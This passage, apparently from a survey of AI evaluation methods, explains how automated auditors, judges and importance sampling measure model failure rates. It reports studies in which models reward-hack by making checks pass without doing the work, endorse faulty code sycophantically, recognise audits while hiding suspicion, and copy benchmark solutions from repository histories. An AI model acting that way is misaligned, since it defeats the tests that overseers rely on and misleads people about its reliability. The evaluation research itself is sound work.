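Hit rates can rank two targets in the wrong order. Suppose the first target fails on 40% of tables with missing months, which make up 2% of ordinary cases, and on 0.2% of everything else. It fails about 1% of ordinary cases overall, but a tester that discovers the weakness will test little else and report a hit rate of about 40%. The second target fails 3% of ordinary cases, with no pattern for a tester to exploit, so the same search finds one or two failures in 50 tests. The second target looks more than ten times better by hit rate, although its users encounter about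 three times as many failures.

### Recovering the everyday failure rate

A tester can concentrate on weak spots and still estimate the everyday rate, provided it knows how strongly it favoured each case. Statisticians call the correction importance sampling:

estimated rate = (1/N) × the sum of f(z) × P(z) / Q(z) over all N tests

Here f(z) is 1 if the target fails case z and 0 if it doesn't. P(z) is the chance that the case turns up in ordinary use, and Q(z) is the chance that the tester picks it.

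Suppose the tester draws half of 1,000 tests from tables with missing months. Each failure on those tests counts as 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, because the tester picks such tables 25 times as often as users do. A failure on any other test counts as 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96. The first target should fail about 200 of the tests with missing months and one of the others, so the estimate is (200 × 0.04 + 1 × 1.96) / 1,000, or 1%. A tester that used only tables with missing months would estimate 0.8%, because weighting can't recover failures on cases it never tests.

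In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied this to school mathematics problems. They turned nine problems into templates and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily around particular values. On one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, involved the fraction 2/7. Their program starts by giving all versions an equal chance of being drawn, then shifts over ten rounds towards values that appear in failures. It always keeps some equal-chance draws so that every version can still be drawn.

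In the best case, the program needed 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling for the same precision. In most other cases, the reduction ranged from none to 17-fold. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.025% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 0.061%, with a failure meaning that the majority of 16 answers was wrong. The program gave the two models different tests, but their failure rates are comparable because both are estimated over the same 100,000 versions. The correction also works for the randomness in a target's answers to a single request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that, for most requests, estimates from importance sampling with 1,000 answers closely matched those from ordinary sampling with 10,000.

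When an agent writes its tests freely, usually neither P nor Q is known. Petri's auditor, for example, invents a whole conversation from a short seed. It could have written many other conversations from that seed, and nobody knows how often users have conversations like the one it wrote. An operator could in principle calculate Q from the probabilities that the auditor's language model assigned to each word, but P would still be unknown.

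Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) write in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated searches of this kind forfeit "the probabilistic interpretation". Their method defines an artificial distribution of prompts, P, by drawing random points and converting each into a prompt with a fixed rule based on how another language model represents words. It then narrows the sample in stages, keeping the prompts that bring out the worst behaviour and generating similar ones. If it keeps the worst tenth at each of two stages, and 30% of the final sample crosses the chosen threshold, the estimated probability of crossing that threshold under P is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

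Eshra and colleagues used the method to measure overlong answers in 12 models and endless repetition in ten of them, with as few as 200 tests per estimate. The results are comparable because every target faces the same distribution of prompts. But the rule is not designed to produce prompts that a user would write, and a different rule gave substantially different probabilities. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

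### Attempts, judges and chance

A failure rate also depends on how many attempts count as one test. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) calculate that a failure with a 1% chance per attempt has a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²). They chose 392 because a published study had compared a method given 392 attempts per request with one given a single attempt.

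The longer audits by Ahlqvist and colleagues, in which the auditor could back up and try several branches, have the same effect. Scoring each audit by its worst branch, counting only branches that kept to the seed, raised the average score for concerning behaviour from 0.23 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.13 to 0.28 for Claude Opus 4.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the targets had not changed. The auditor produced a median of eight or nine branches for these two targets but only five for GPT-5.5, so taking the worst branch is a harsher measure for the Claude models than for GPT-5.5.

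Researchers can separate the remaining sources of variation by changing one at a time.

| Source | Why it moves the score | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Targets behave differently, which is what the test should measure | Change the target and keep everything else |
| Auditor | One auditor presses harder than another, or in different places | Have several auditors test the same targets from the same seeds |
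| Judge | Judges differ in strictness and make different mistakes | Have several judges score the same saved transcripts |
| Scenario | A target may handle health questions well and legal ones badly | Compare results across many seeds |
| Chance | The same models and seed produce a new conversation each time | Repeat the run without changing anything |

A judge can create a difference between two equally safe targets. If a target's true failure rate is α, the rate that the judge reports is, on average:

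reported rate = (share of failures caught) × α + (share of sound cases wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets both fail half the time and a judge grades about 80% of each target's answers correctly, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. For the first target, the judge catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of sound answers. For the second, it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of sound answers. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't show this difference, so the researchers recommend reporting both kinds of error for each target.

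Scores also depend on which findings count. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), language models looked for defects in code. When only findings graded as serious enough to block a release counted, the original model caught 33 of 110 defects and its stronger replacement caught 4. When every finding counted, the original caught 35% and the stronger model 59%, but they also flagged 19% and 34% of correct code, respectively. The same change of model could therefore look like a large drop or an improvement, depending on a threshold that a summary might not mention.

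### Checking an audit that has no labelled answers

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured several of these sources together in *When No Benchmark Exists*. Their example is a Norwegian public agency that must choose between language models but has no labelled safety benchmark in Norwegian. Their tool, SimpleAudit, has an auditor hold a short conversation with the target about each scenario. A judge rates each conversation from 0 (the most severe failure) to 4, and the tool rescales the average to 0–100.

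With no correct answers to compare against, Gautam and colleagues ask whether the scores pass a chain of three checks:

- The scores should respond to a known difference in safety.
- The choice of target should affect them more than the choice of auditor or judge.
- They should be stable when someone repeats the audit.

The main experiment used eight Norwegian scenarios. The targets were three sizes of Qwen3.5, each in its normal version and in one altered to stop refusing harmful requests. Auditors and judges were at least as capable as the target, and each combination ran ten times. With the more capable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of the normal version had a 0.89 to 1.00 probability of outscoring a randomly chosen run of the altered one, where 0.5 would be chance.

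For the second check, Gautam and colleagues calculated partial η², which is the variation due to one factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation.

| Factor | All targets | Normal versions only |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Auditor | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 0.69 |

These shares need not add up to 1, because each has a different denominator. Dividing each share by one minus itself makes them comparable. By that measure, the auditor caused 37% as much variation as the target across all targets, and 45% as much among the normal versions. The 45% figure is closer to a buyer's situation, since few buyers consider a model stripped of its safeguards. The normal versions ranged from 4 to 35 billion parameters, so the auditor's relative influence would probably be even greater among more evenly matched candidates.

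For the third check, they measured how far the average of fewer runs was from the average of all ten. For normal targets, the gap fell from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine, and they concluded that ten runs are stable to within about a point. This is too optimistic because the nine runs are also part of the ten-run average. Leaving one run out of that average shifts it by only a ninth of the run's distance from it. Since 8.3 / 9 is about 0.9, the overlap explains the whole improvement. If the runs are independent, the typical error of a ten-run average for one scenario is nearly 3 points, though averaging over several scenarios reduces it.

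Ten runs were still enough to detect moderate differences. In a larger trial with 36 scenarios, the 27-billion-parameter version of a model called Borealis averaged 43.7, while Gemma 3 of the same size averaged 37.6. Individual runs varied by about 5 points, so Borealis's six-point lead had a margin of error of about four points. With only one run of each model, the chance of ranking them in the wrong order would have been about one in five. Borealis had fewer of the most severe failures overall (15.3% of scenarios against 22.8%), but more in the language category.

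Differences between targets were more reliable than absolute scores because some of a judge's error cancels out. If a strict judge takes 10 points off both targets, the difference stays the same. This works only if the judge is equally strict with both, and Chouldechova and colleagues' example shows that we can't assume this. But the more capable judges mostly disagreed by one step on the scale, and seldom about whether a failure was severe.

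The auditor's influence does not cancel out in the same way. Stronger auditors lowered the scores of the safe targets, and when GPT-5 was the auditor, the differences between their scores nearly vanished. An auditor that drives every target to failure is useful for finding faults, but its scores can't be used to rank the targets, so Gautam and colleagues advise matching the auditor's ability to that of the targets.

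Gautam and colleagues put Petri through the same checks. Its score for "concerning" behaviour passed all three. But of its 38 scores, 13 never rose above the minimum in this test, and only 14 clearly varied with the target's safety or size. The score for "bizarre" behaviour depended mainly on the target but did not reliably separate normal models from altered ones. A team that wants to compare models with Petri should therefore choose which score to use before seeing the results. Passing the checks also doesn't prove that a score predicts safety in a real Norwegian office, as they acknowledge.

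### What the auditor reads beforehand

Even with the same auditor, extra reading material can change the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested this on coding tasks with Petri in October 2026. The auditors were GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Some auditors got no extra material. Others got either a real codebase to make their scenarios more lifelike, or the abstract of a related benchmark and records of the target's answers on it.

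The table shows average scores from a panel of three judges, on a scale of 1 to 10 where higher scores mean worse behaviour. Reward hacking here means making a project's checks report success without doing the work. Sycophancy means endorsing a faulty code change under pressure from the user. Almost every figure comes from 20 audits and has a margin of error of about one point.

| Behaviour | Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Benchmark records |
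|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Reward hacking | Grok | DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Reward hacking | Grok | Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek | 5.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Sycophancy | Grok | DeepSeek | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
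| Sycophancy | Grok | Grok | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

With no extra material, Grok scored 1.7 for reward hacking under one auditor and 4.8 under the other. With the benchmark records and Grok as auditor, it scored 9.1. Depending on which score they saw, a reader who saw only one could conclude that Grok almost never cheats or that it cheats whenever it can.

When GPT-5.6 Sol audited for sycophancy without extra material, DeepSeek looked clearly worse than Grok (5.7 against 3.4, where higher is worse). With the codebase, Grok looked slightly worse than DeepSeek (5.0 against 4.1). The margins of error overlap in the second case, so the reversal may be due to chance, but DeepSeek no longer looked clearly worse. When Grok was the auditor, DeepSeek scored much worse than Grok in every condition.

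Slater and colleagues expected the records to help auditors by showing how each target tends to misbehave. But when they gave auditors only the benchmark's abstract, which mentions tricks such as deleting a failing test, most of the rise in reward hacking still appeared. The auditors seem to have learned mainly what kind of situation to set up. With differently worded seeds for the same behaviour, the records no longer had an effect, while a library of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairings. The experiment doesn't show whether the codebase limited the auditor's imagination or the more realistic setting led the targets to behave better.

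Missing data can also distort a comparison. In a third set of audits, on compliance with harmful requests, safety filters blocked GPT-5.6 Sol from acting as auditor unless it had the codebase, so Slater and colleagues had to leave the blocked pairings out of the analysis. They recommend piloting several auditors before relying on any one auditor's scores.

### Whether the target notices the test

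A comparison is also unfair if one target recognises the test and another doesn't. In their September 2026 work on realism, Ahlqvist and colleagues asked targets to tell audits from real use. A target that could not tell them apart would pick the audit as more realistic half the time. They also had a judge score how openly each target voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

The table shows one version of the method, in which Claude Opus 4.7 is the auditor and each of its moves goes through 11 rounds of revision. The suspicion and concern scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

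| Target | Picked the audit as more realistic | Voiced suspicion | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% → 83% | 24 → 2 | 23 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 35% | 13 → 2 | 10 → 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% → 11% | 19 → below 1 | 14 → 16 |

Targets almost stopped voicing suspicion in the revised audits, but they may still have recognized the tests. Opus 4.7 hardly ever mentioned a test, yet it identified the real conversation 89% of the time when asked. A low suspicion score is therefore weak evidence that a target behaved as it would in real use.

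Realism also affected the comparison. Haiku 4.5 scored 9 points worse than Opus 4.7 for concerning behaviour in ordinary audits and 20 points worse in the revised ones. Sonnet 4.6 went from 4 points better than Opus 4.7 to 2 points worse, although gaps this small could be noise. Since the weaker model is much more likely to mistake an audit for real use, some of the difference between models in ordinary audits may come from how well they recognise a test.

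The revision process also differs between targets, because a copy of each target criticises the auditor's drafts. In the main experiment, which used Sonnet 4.6 as auditor, a judge rated how closely audits followed their seeds. For GPT-5.5, the rating fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1, a much larger drop than for the other targets. GPT-5.5's criticisms mentioned the seed's purpose in about 9% of cases, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 replaced it as critic in a small follow-up, GPT-5.5's audits followed their seeds closely again. Using one critic for every target would make the tests more alike, though each target might then find them less realistic.

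Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran targets inside the real software that developers use, such as Claude Code. On coding tasks, this raised the share of audits that Sonnet 4.6 picked as more realistic from 9% to 21%, but it made little difference for Opus 4.8 and did not reduce voiced suspicion.

### Making results comparable again

The most direct remedy is to save the cases found by a search and run all of them on every target. But if the search was aimed at one target, the set is biased against it. Suppose a tester saves 50 cases that target A failed, and target B fails 30 of them. B may be no better than A, because the set includes only cases that A failed. A fairer set would include the same number of cases from searches against each target, or only cases from searches against targets outside the comparison. The tester should also rerun A on the cases it failed, since some of its failures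 will have been due to chance.

A conversation is harder to standardize than a question, because the user's next message depends on the target's last reply. A researcher can give every target the same seed and let the conversations diverge, or replay a saved conversation up to the decisive moment, but then the target has to continue from replies that another model wrote. For tasks in a computer environment, the files and databases have to start in the same state each time. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) checked this by carrying out identical actions in five fresh copies of its environment. Only the timestamps differed, so the paper could treat repeated runs as independent.

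Once the set is frozen, it is a fixed benchmark and no longer allows follow-up questions after an unexpected answer. A set built around missing months will not reveal that the next version of the target confuses currencies. Its failure rate also doesn't measure how often the target fails in everyday use, because someone chose the cases for being hard. With a calibrated question bank, the test can still adapt somewhat to each target and score all targets on one scale, but it can only use questions that already exist.

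A team that wants to keep a free-writing auditor can use the same auditor, seeds, judge and settings for every target. This removes differences between setups, but the auditor may still be better at exposing one target than another, which only a second auditor can reveal. Gautam and colleagues treat any change to the setup as a new measuring instrument, so a team that replaces its auditor has to rerun the targets it tested earlier, if they are still available. Because Petri keeps changing, Ahlqvist and colleagues published the exact judge prompts and seed lists behind their results, but they could not prevent the commercial models they used from changing.

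Repeating runs reduces the effect of chance but uses more tokens, the word fragments that language models process. An average SimpleAudit run used 422,000 tokens, and a Petri run on the same scenarios used 717,000. Testing each of two targets ten times with each of three auditors takes 60 runs, or about 25 million tokens with SimpleAudit and 43 million with Petri.

Publishing full traces lets other people look for errors that more runs would only repeat, such as a judge's misreading of one target's style of refusal. They can have a new judge score the saved conversations, which takes relatively few tokens because the judge accounted for only 18% of SimpleAudit's total. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often leave out how they calculated their rates, and that faulty comparisons usually can't be corrected afterwards without very detailed records. Privacy can prevent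 publication, however. Ahlqvist and colleagues withheld the Claude Code conversations they used as examples of real use because the donors had agreed only to internal use. Even with full traces, finding out what a different auditor would have asked takes a new run.

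## Intermediate feedback and written explanations

Developers can learn from a failure rate how often a system fails, but not what to fix. Zhuge and colleagues make this criticism of SWE-bench, a fixed benchmark of software repairs, which reports the share of problems an agent solved without showing where its other attempts went wrong. An evaluator agent can identify which requirement failed, where the problem began and what evidence supports the verdict. This detail helps developers only if it is accurate and they can act on it.

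### One fault, five kinds of feedback

This time, the coding agent that has to draw a bar chart of monthly sales saves the chart in the right folder, but the bars for November and December are missing. In its third step, the agent converted the sales figures from text to numbers, and figures with a comma, such as "1,200", became blanks.

| Form of feedback | Example | What the developer still has to find out |
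|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 67% | Which requirement failed |
| Verdict per requirement | Saved in the folder: met. Bar chart: met. One bar per month: not met | Why two bars are missing |
| First faulty step | Step 3, converting the figures to numbers | What went wrong in that step |
| Critique | The conversion can't read figures with commas, so remove the commas first | Whether this diagnosis is right |
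| Report with cited evidence | The critique, with the two rows of the table, the line of code and the image | Whether the three cited items support the diagnosis |

Identifying the first faulty step is useful because the later steps may be sound. Here the drawing code correctly drew the data it received, but a developer who saw only the chart might waste an hour debugging that code.

Most forms of intermediate feedback and written explanation don't require an agent. A fixed test suite can report each requirement separately, and a model judge can write a critique. An agent adds what You and colleagues call "traceable evidence", which lets a reader go from the verdict to the file or test result behind it. A model judge that never saw that evidence could write the same critique only by guessing.

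Developers can use feedback after a run to fix the system, try again or train the next version. Feedback during a run could stop the agent at step 3, before it continues working on a chart with missing data. But a mistaken warning could also make the agent abandon correct work.

Zhuge and colleagues suggest that finding and fixing problems during a run may be the greatest strength of agent judges. They did not test this, and they describe intermediate feedback as "not fully exploited here". Later experiments tested feedback at both points.

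### Critiques that improve the next attempt

Song, Pfister and Song (2026), in *VQQA*, used critiques to improve videos from generators that they could not retrain. The only thing their system can change is the prompt. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator makes a video from the current prompt.
2. One agent writes questions about the video, such as whether it shows exactly three fish.
3. Another agent inspects the video and gives a score from 0 to 100 for each question.
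4. A third agent reads the questions with low scores and rewrites the prompt to fix those flaws.

At the end, a vision-language model rates all the videos against the user's original prompt, and the system returns the best one. The table shows average scores on T2V-CompBench, a set of 1,400 prompts that combine several objects, actions or attributes.

| Method | CogVideoX-5B | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
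| Original prompt, no selection | 41.9 | 55.9 |
| Prompt rewritten without looking at a video | 48.6 | Not reported |
| Best of five videos, chosen by Gemini 3 Pro | 47.3 | 59.0 |
| Best of five videos, chosen by the VQAScore tool | 48.7 | 59.5 |
| VQQA with Gemini 3 Pro, four rounds of rewriting | 53.5 | 61.8 |

VQQA beat every baseline on both generators, but about half of its gain over the original prompt on each also appeared when Gemini 3 Pro picked the best of five videos. The rest came from rewriting the prompt, which can help even without feedback. A separate program that rewrote prompts without using the video raised CogVideoX's score by almost seven points. Song and colleagues did not test that program combined with a choice among five videos, so the critiques could have contributed less than the table suggests.

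Critiques also can't give a generator abilities it lacks. VQQA raised CogVideoX's score for showing the right number of objects from 37 to 51, but the motion score rose by only one point, less than it did from picking the best of five videos. *VISTA* (2025), a similar system, has the language model check whether a flaw comes from the prompt or the generator's limits before it suggests a change.

Giving the rewriting agent an overall score for how well each video matched the original prompt, in addition to the critiques, didn't help. The average hardly changed with Gemini 3 Pro and fell from 54.1 to 52.7 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The score was useful for choosing among the finished videos. Always taking the last video instead lowered the average by about one point, which Song and colleagues attribute to rewrites that fix a detail but drift from the user's request.

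Asking specific questions about a video revealed more flaws than asking for general criticism. VQQA identified 82% of the flaws on a reference list, compared with 70% when the same model looked for flaws directly. Its questions covered 97% of the flaws, so most of the misses came from wrong answers about the video. Misreading the evidence was also a common error among agents that judged files and web searches. However, language models compiled the reference list and matched the questions to it, so people might count the flaws differently.

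### Feedback for choosing answers and for training

A program can also use a judge's verdict without reading its explanation. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters as a verifier, a judge that decides whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. It checks the solution forwards, from the given facts to the answer, and backwards, from the answer to the conditions in the problem. It can also run Python code to check calculations.

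For each problem, another model wrote up to 128 solutions, and the program chose the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct.

| Verifier | MATH500 | GSM8K | Gaokao2023 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained verifier with tools | 79.0 | 93.3 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think, without tools | 72.4 | 92.2 | 51.9 | 36.7 |
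| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scores each step | 70.2 | 95.4 | 54.3 | 46.7 |

The trained verifier came first on three of the four sets. On AIME24, which has only 30 problems, it beat the model that scores each step by two problems. Its lead over Qwen3-4B-Think could come from the tools, the extra training or both. Zhang, Fu and colleagues also report gains in a second setup, where the solving model revised its solution using the verifier's critique.

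*RewardHarness* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an agentic judge to train an image editor. Given an instruction such as "remove the lamp", the judge selects written guidelines and inspection procedures from a small library, applies them to the edited image and produces a score. Training then makes high-scoring edits more likely, without giving the editor the judge's reasoning.

The reasoning did help to improve the judge. Zhang, Wei and colleagues started with an empty library and 100 examples of human preferences. After each round, an agent read the judge's reasoning on the cases it got right and wrong, and looked for the cause of each error. If the judge had overlooked a criterion, the agent proposed a new guideline; if the judge had reported something that wasn't in the image, it proposed a new inspection procedure. The system kept a change only if accuracy rose on examples set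 aside for this check. It accepted 41% of the proposed procedures but only 8% of the proposed guidelines.

They then trained the same editor with two different judges. EditReward, the alternative, is a conventional scoring model trained on about 200,000 human preferences. The table shows results on ImgEdit-Bench, where a higher score is better.

| Type of edit | Before training | Trained with EditReward | Trained with RewardHarness |
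|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 3.32 | 3.45 | 3.52 |
| Changing the background | 3.47 | 3.69 | 4.22 |
| Adding an object | 3.27 | 4.21 | 4.03 |
| Removing an object | 2.90 | 2.58 | 2.19 |

RewardHarness produced a slightly better editor overall than EditReward. But training with either judge made the editor worse at removing objects, and the decline was larger with RewardHarness. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have missed this. Training against a judge can reward the judge's mistakes. That may have happened here, if the judge gave high scores to edits that left the object in place, but the results don't establish the cause.

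### When to stop a run

To give feedback during a run, an evaluator must judge unfinished work. Many verifiers score each step as an agent works, and a simple rule is to stop the agent when a score falls below a set limit. But every extra step is another chance to stop a good run by mistake. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a successful run of 20 steps has a 64% chance of triggering at least one.

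Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, turn the scores into a stopping rule with a limit on false alarms over the whole run. The method needs a calibration set, which is a collection of past runs with their step scores and final outcomes. It doesn't need anyone to label the individual steps. After step t of a new run, it calculates:

M_t = ((1 − g_t) / g_t) × (π / (1 − π))

Here g_t is the estimated chance that the run will succeed, given all the scores so far, and π is the share of calibration runs that succeeded. M_t estimates how many times as common this sequence of scores is among failing runs as among successful ones. Suppose 60% of calibration runs succeeded and the estimated chance of success after three steps is 20%. Then M_t = (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4) = 6. The program stops the run if M_t exceeds a threshold.

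To set the threshold, the program takes successful calibration runs that it didn't use to estimate g_t and records the highest value of M_t in each one. Using the highest value accounts for the repeated checks. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the threshold will stop at most 10% of successful runs. With 100 successful calibration runs, the program ranks their highest values from low to high and uses the 96th as the threshold. Only four of those runs would have set off an alarm, and the gap between 4% and 10% allows for chance variation in the sample. With fewer than 29 successful calibration runs, no threshold can give this confidence, so the program never stops a run.

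The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. The developer's limit on false alarms was 40%.

| Stopping rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Raw verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator stayed within the limit and caught most failures. Using the raw scores caught slightly more failures but stopped well over half of the good runs. A calibrated threshold on the latest score also stayed within the limit but missed most failures, partly because it did not use the pattern of earlier scores.

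A limit of 40% is loose, however, and stopping 31% of good runs makes sense only if restarting takes little compute. The savings can also be small. On the MATH problems, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the correct answers. On its best dataset, E-valuator kept up to 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens. The other stopping rules saved less.

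The guarantee covers only runs that resemble the calibration runs. If a developer changes the agent or gives it a different kind of task, the old threshold may stop too many good runs. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred calibration runs were enough. These are easy to collect for a busy product but not for a new one. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the program will catch failures, which depends on how informative the verifier's scores are. And a stopping rule doesn't identify what the agent should fix. In the chart example, it might halt the run after step 3, but someone would still have to find the commas.

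### Errors that judges miss

A detailed critique is useful only if the judge notices the error. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice errors planted in the work of research agents, which search for information and write long reports. A language model altered only one step of a run or one passage of a report. Two annotators checked that each altered copy contained the intended error and that the original did not. Judges scored both versions separately, and a judge passed if it gave the original a higher score.

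| Location of the error | Pairs | Best judge | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

These figures more likely reflect judges that gave both copies the same score, which counted as a miss, than judges that guessed. Qwen3-32B detected none of the 140 reasoning errors, which would be very unlikely if it had scored the copies at random. The planted errors also vary in importance. One reverses a recommendation about which traffic model to use, and another changes "admits" to "admit". Ignoring that grammar mistake when rating a whole report doesn't make a judge unreliable.

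Errors about evidence matter more, and judges often missed them. GPT-5.4 detected 10 of 11 cases in which the agent used the wrong tool, but only 37% of cases in which a claim cited a source that didn't support it or appeared in no source. The best judge on those evidence errors, Claude Opus 4.7, detected 52%. So a reader who trusts a report because a judge approved it could easily rely on an unsupported claim.

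Judges detected more reasoning errors when they rated single steps instead of whole runs. GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. Rating single steps is still easier than finding the first faulty step in a long run, because the test measures whether a judge prefers the sound version of a step to the faulty one. A developer has only one version of each step and doesn't know which steps are faulty.

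Asking strong judges to write a short analysis before scoring helped them assess final reports against a list of criteria, but it did not consistently help them assess the steps of a run.

All of these were model judges. An agent judge might catch more of the unsupported claims by checking the sources, but it would still have to read the sources correctly.

### Clear requirements and wrong reasons

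Judges do much better when they know exactly what to check. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 language models 2,458 pairs, each containing a requirement and a piece of an agent's work. The work included research reports and records of coding agents, which averaged about 49,000 tokens. People had labelled whether the work met each requirement.

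The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the best judge of coding work, GPT-5.4, had 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding work against the final labels. When rating whole research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro had detected only 33% of the planted errors. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but a judge could reasonably be expected to do better when asked a specific question than when it has to notice an unnamed fault. Peng and colleagues also removed ambiguous requirements, about 6% of the total, which made the task easier than it would be in ordinary use.

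Combining the questions to save money can undo some of this benefit. When a judge checked four or five requirements in one call, every model tested became less accurate on coding work, often by more than ten points. The effect on research reports was small and mixed.

One of their examples, condensed from a real case, shows how a judge can give a true reason for a wrong verdict. A coding assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant refuses, saying that a rule forbids it. This violates the requirement being judged, which is that the assistant must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The judge passes the assistant anyway because it "refused to reveal secrets". That reason is accurate and easy to confirm in the record, but it doesn't address whether the assistant disclosed its instructions.

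Peng and colleagues found two common errors in the judges' explanations. Some judges treated partial evidence as full success, and others added conditions that were not in the requirement. A reader can catch both errors by comparing the explanation with the exact wording of the requirement, but would miss them by checking only that the cited evidence exists.

A second judge can help find these errors if it is a different model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 made mostly different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding work. When only one of two judges is wrong about a yes-or-no requirement, they disagree, and a person can review that case. Asking the same model several times and taking the majority verdict also helped, but most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

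ProbeAgent's tests of its own explanations showed that explanations of why a target failed are less certain than verdicts on whether it failed. In the chart example, anyone can see that the bars are missing, but it is only a hypothesis that the commas caused this. The developer can test it by removing the commas and running the program again.

### Whether explanations help people find faults

The human graders in the study by Zhuge and colleagues sometimes admitted mistakes after a colleague pointed to evidence they had overlooked, such as an error message that revealed a small but serious bug. In the studies of Amazon's supply-chain agents and Mind2Web 2, human reviewers also found their own mistakes after an AI judge disagreed with them.

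In those two cases, the judge's disagreement prompted people to look again. A flag without an explanation might have worked as well. A confident explanation can also mislead, as when the supply-chain expert at first accepted an agent's mistaken account of a forecast.

To test this directly, researchers could give one group of reviewers only the judge's verdicts and another group the verdicts with explanations, including some wrong ones. They could then measure how many real faults each group found, how much sound work it rejected and how long it took. If explanations save time but make reviewers accept more of the judge's mistakes, a team might prefer to show the cited evidence before the judge's argument.

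## Where fixed benchmarks go wrong

Several accuracy figures for evaluator agents, including tier accuracy, depend on a fixed benchmark's result being correct. But fixed benchmarks have faults too. Test items leak into training data, scores cluster near the maximum, developers tune their systems to known items, and some tasks or scoring rules are wrong.

### Leaked test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model solves a task if its code passes tests it can't see. OpenAI released the set in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact task description for at least some tasks.

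OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter named "edit_only" that the task description did not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that the project may have added this parameter around version 4.1.

To find out how far the leakage went, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, with 15 turns per task to get them to reveal details they could know only from training. A model judge rated each reply, and GPT-5 adjusted its approach based on the ratings. In the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away itself. Gemini 3 Flash recited a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure how many points this added to the models' scores.

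Leakage can begin before a developer fine-tunes a model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models, which have had only their initial training, can reproduce complete benchmark questions and reference answers that are not in the prompt.

The AI system being tested can also find the answer during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis dropped a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' saved histories. This is easy to prevent. In its *SWE-bench Verified* setup, the research group Epoch AI deletes all history after the original bug report and blocks network access.

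An adaptive tester reduces leakage because it can write new questions after the target was trained, so the target can't have memorised them. The protection is weaker if the tester reuses published prompts, as Evaluation Agent does in its restricted mode, or closely copies a question from its own training data. Using an agent as the judge doesn't reduce leakage by itself, because a memorised fix works as well as an original one and a judge that inspects the finished code should pass both.

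### Scores too close to separate

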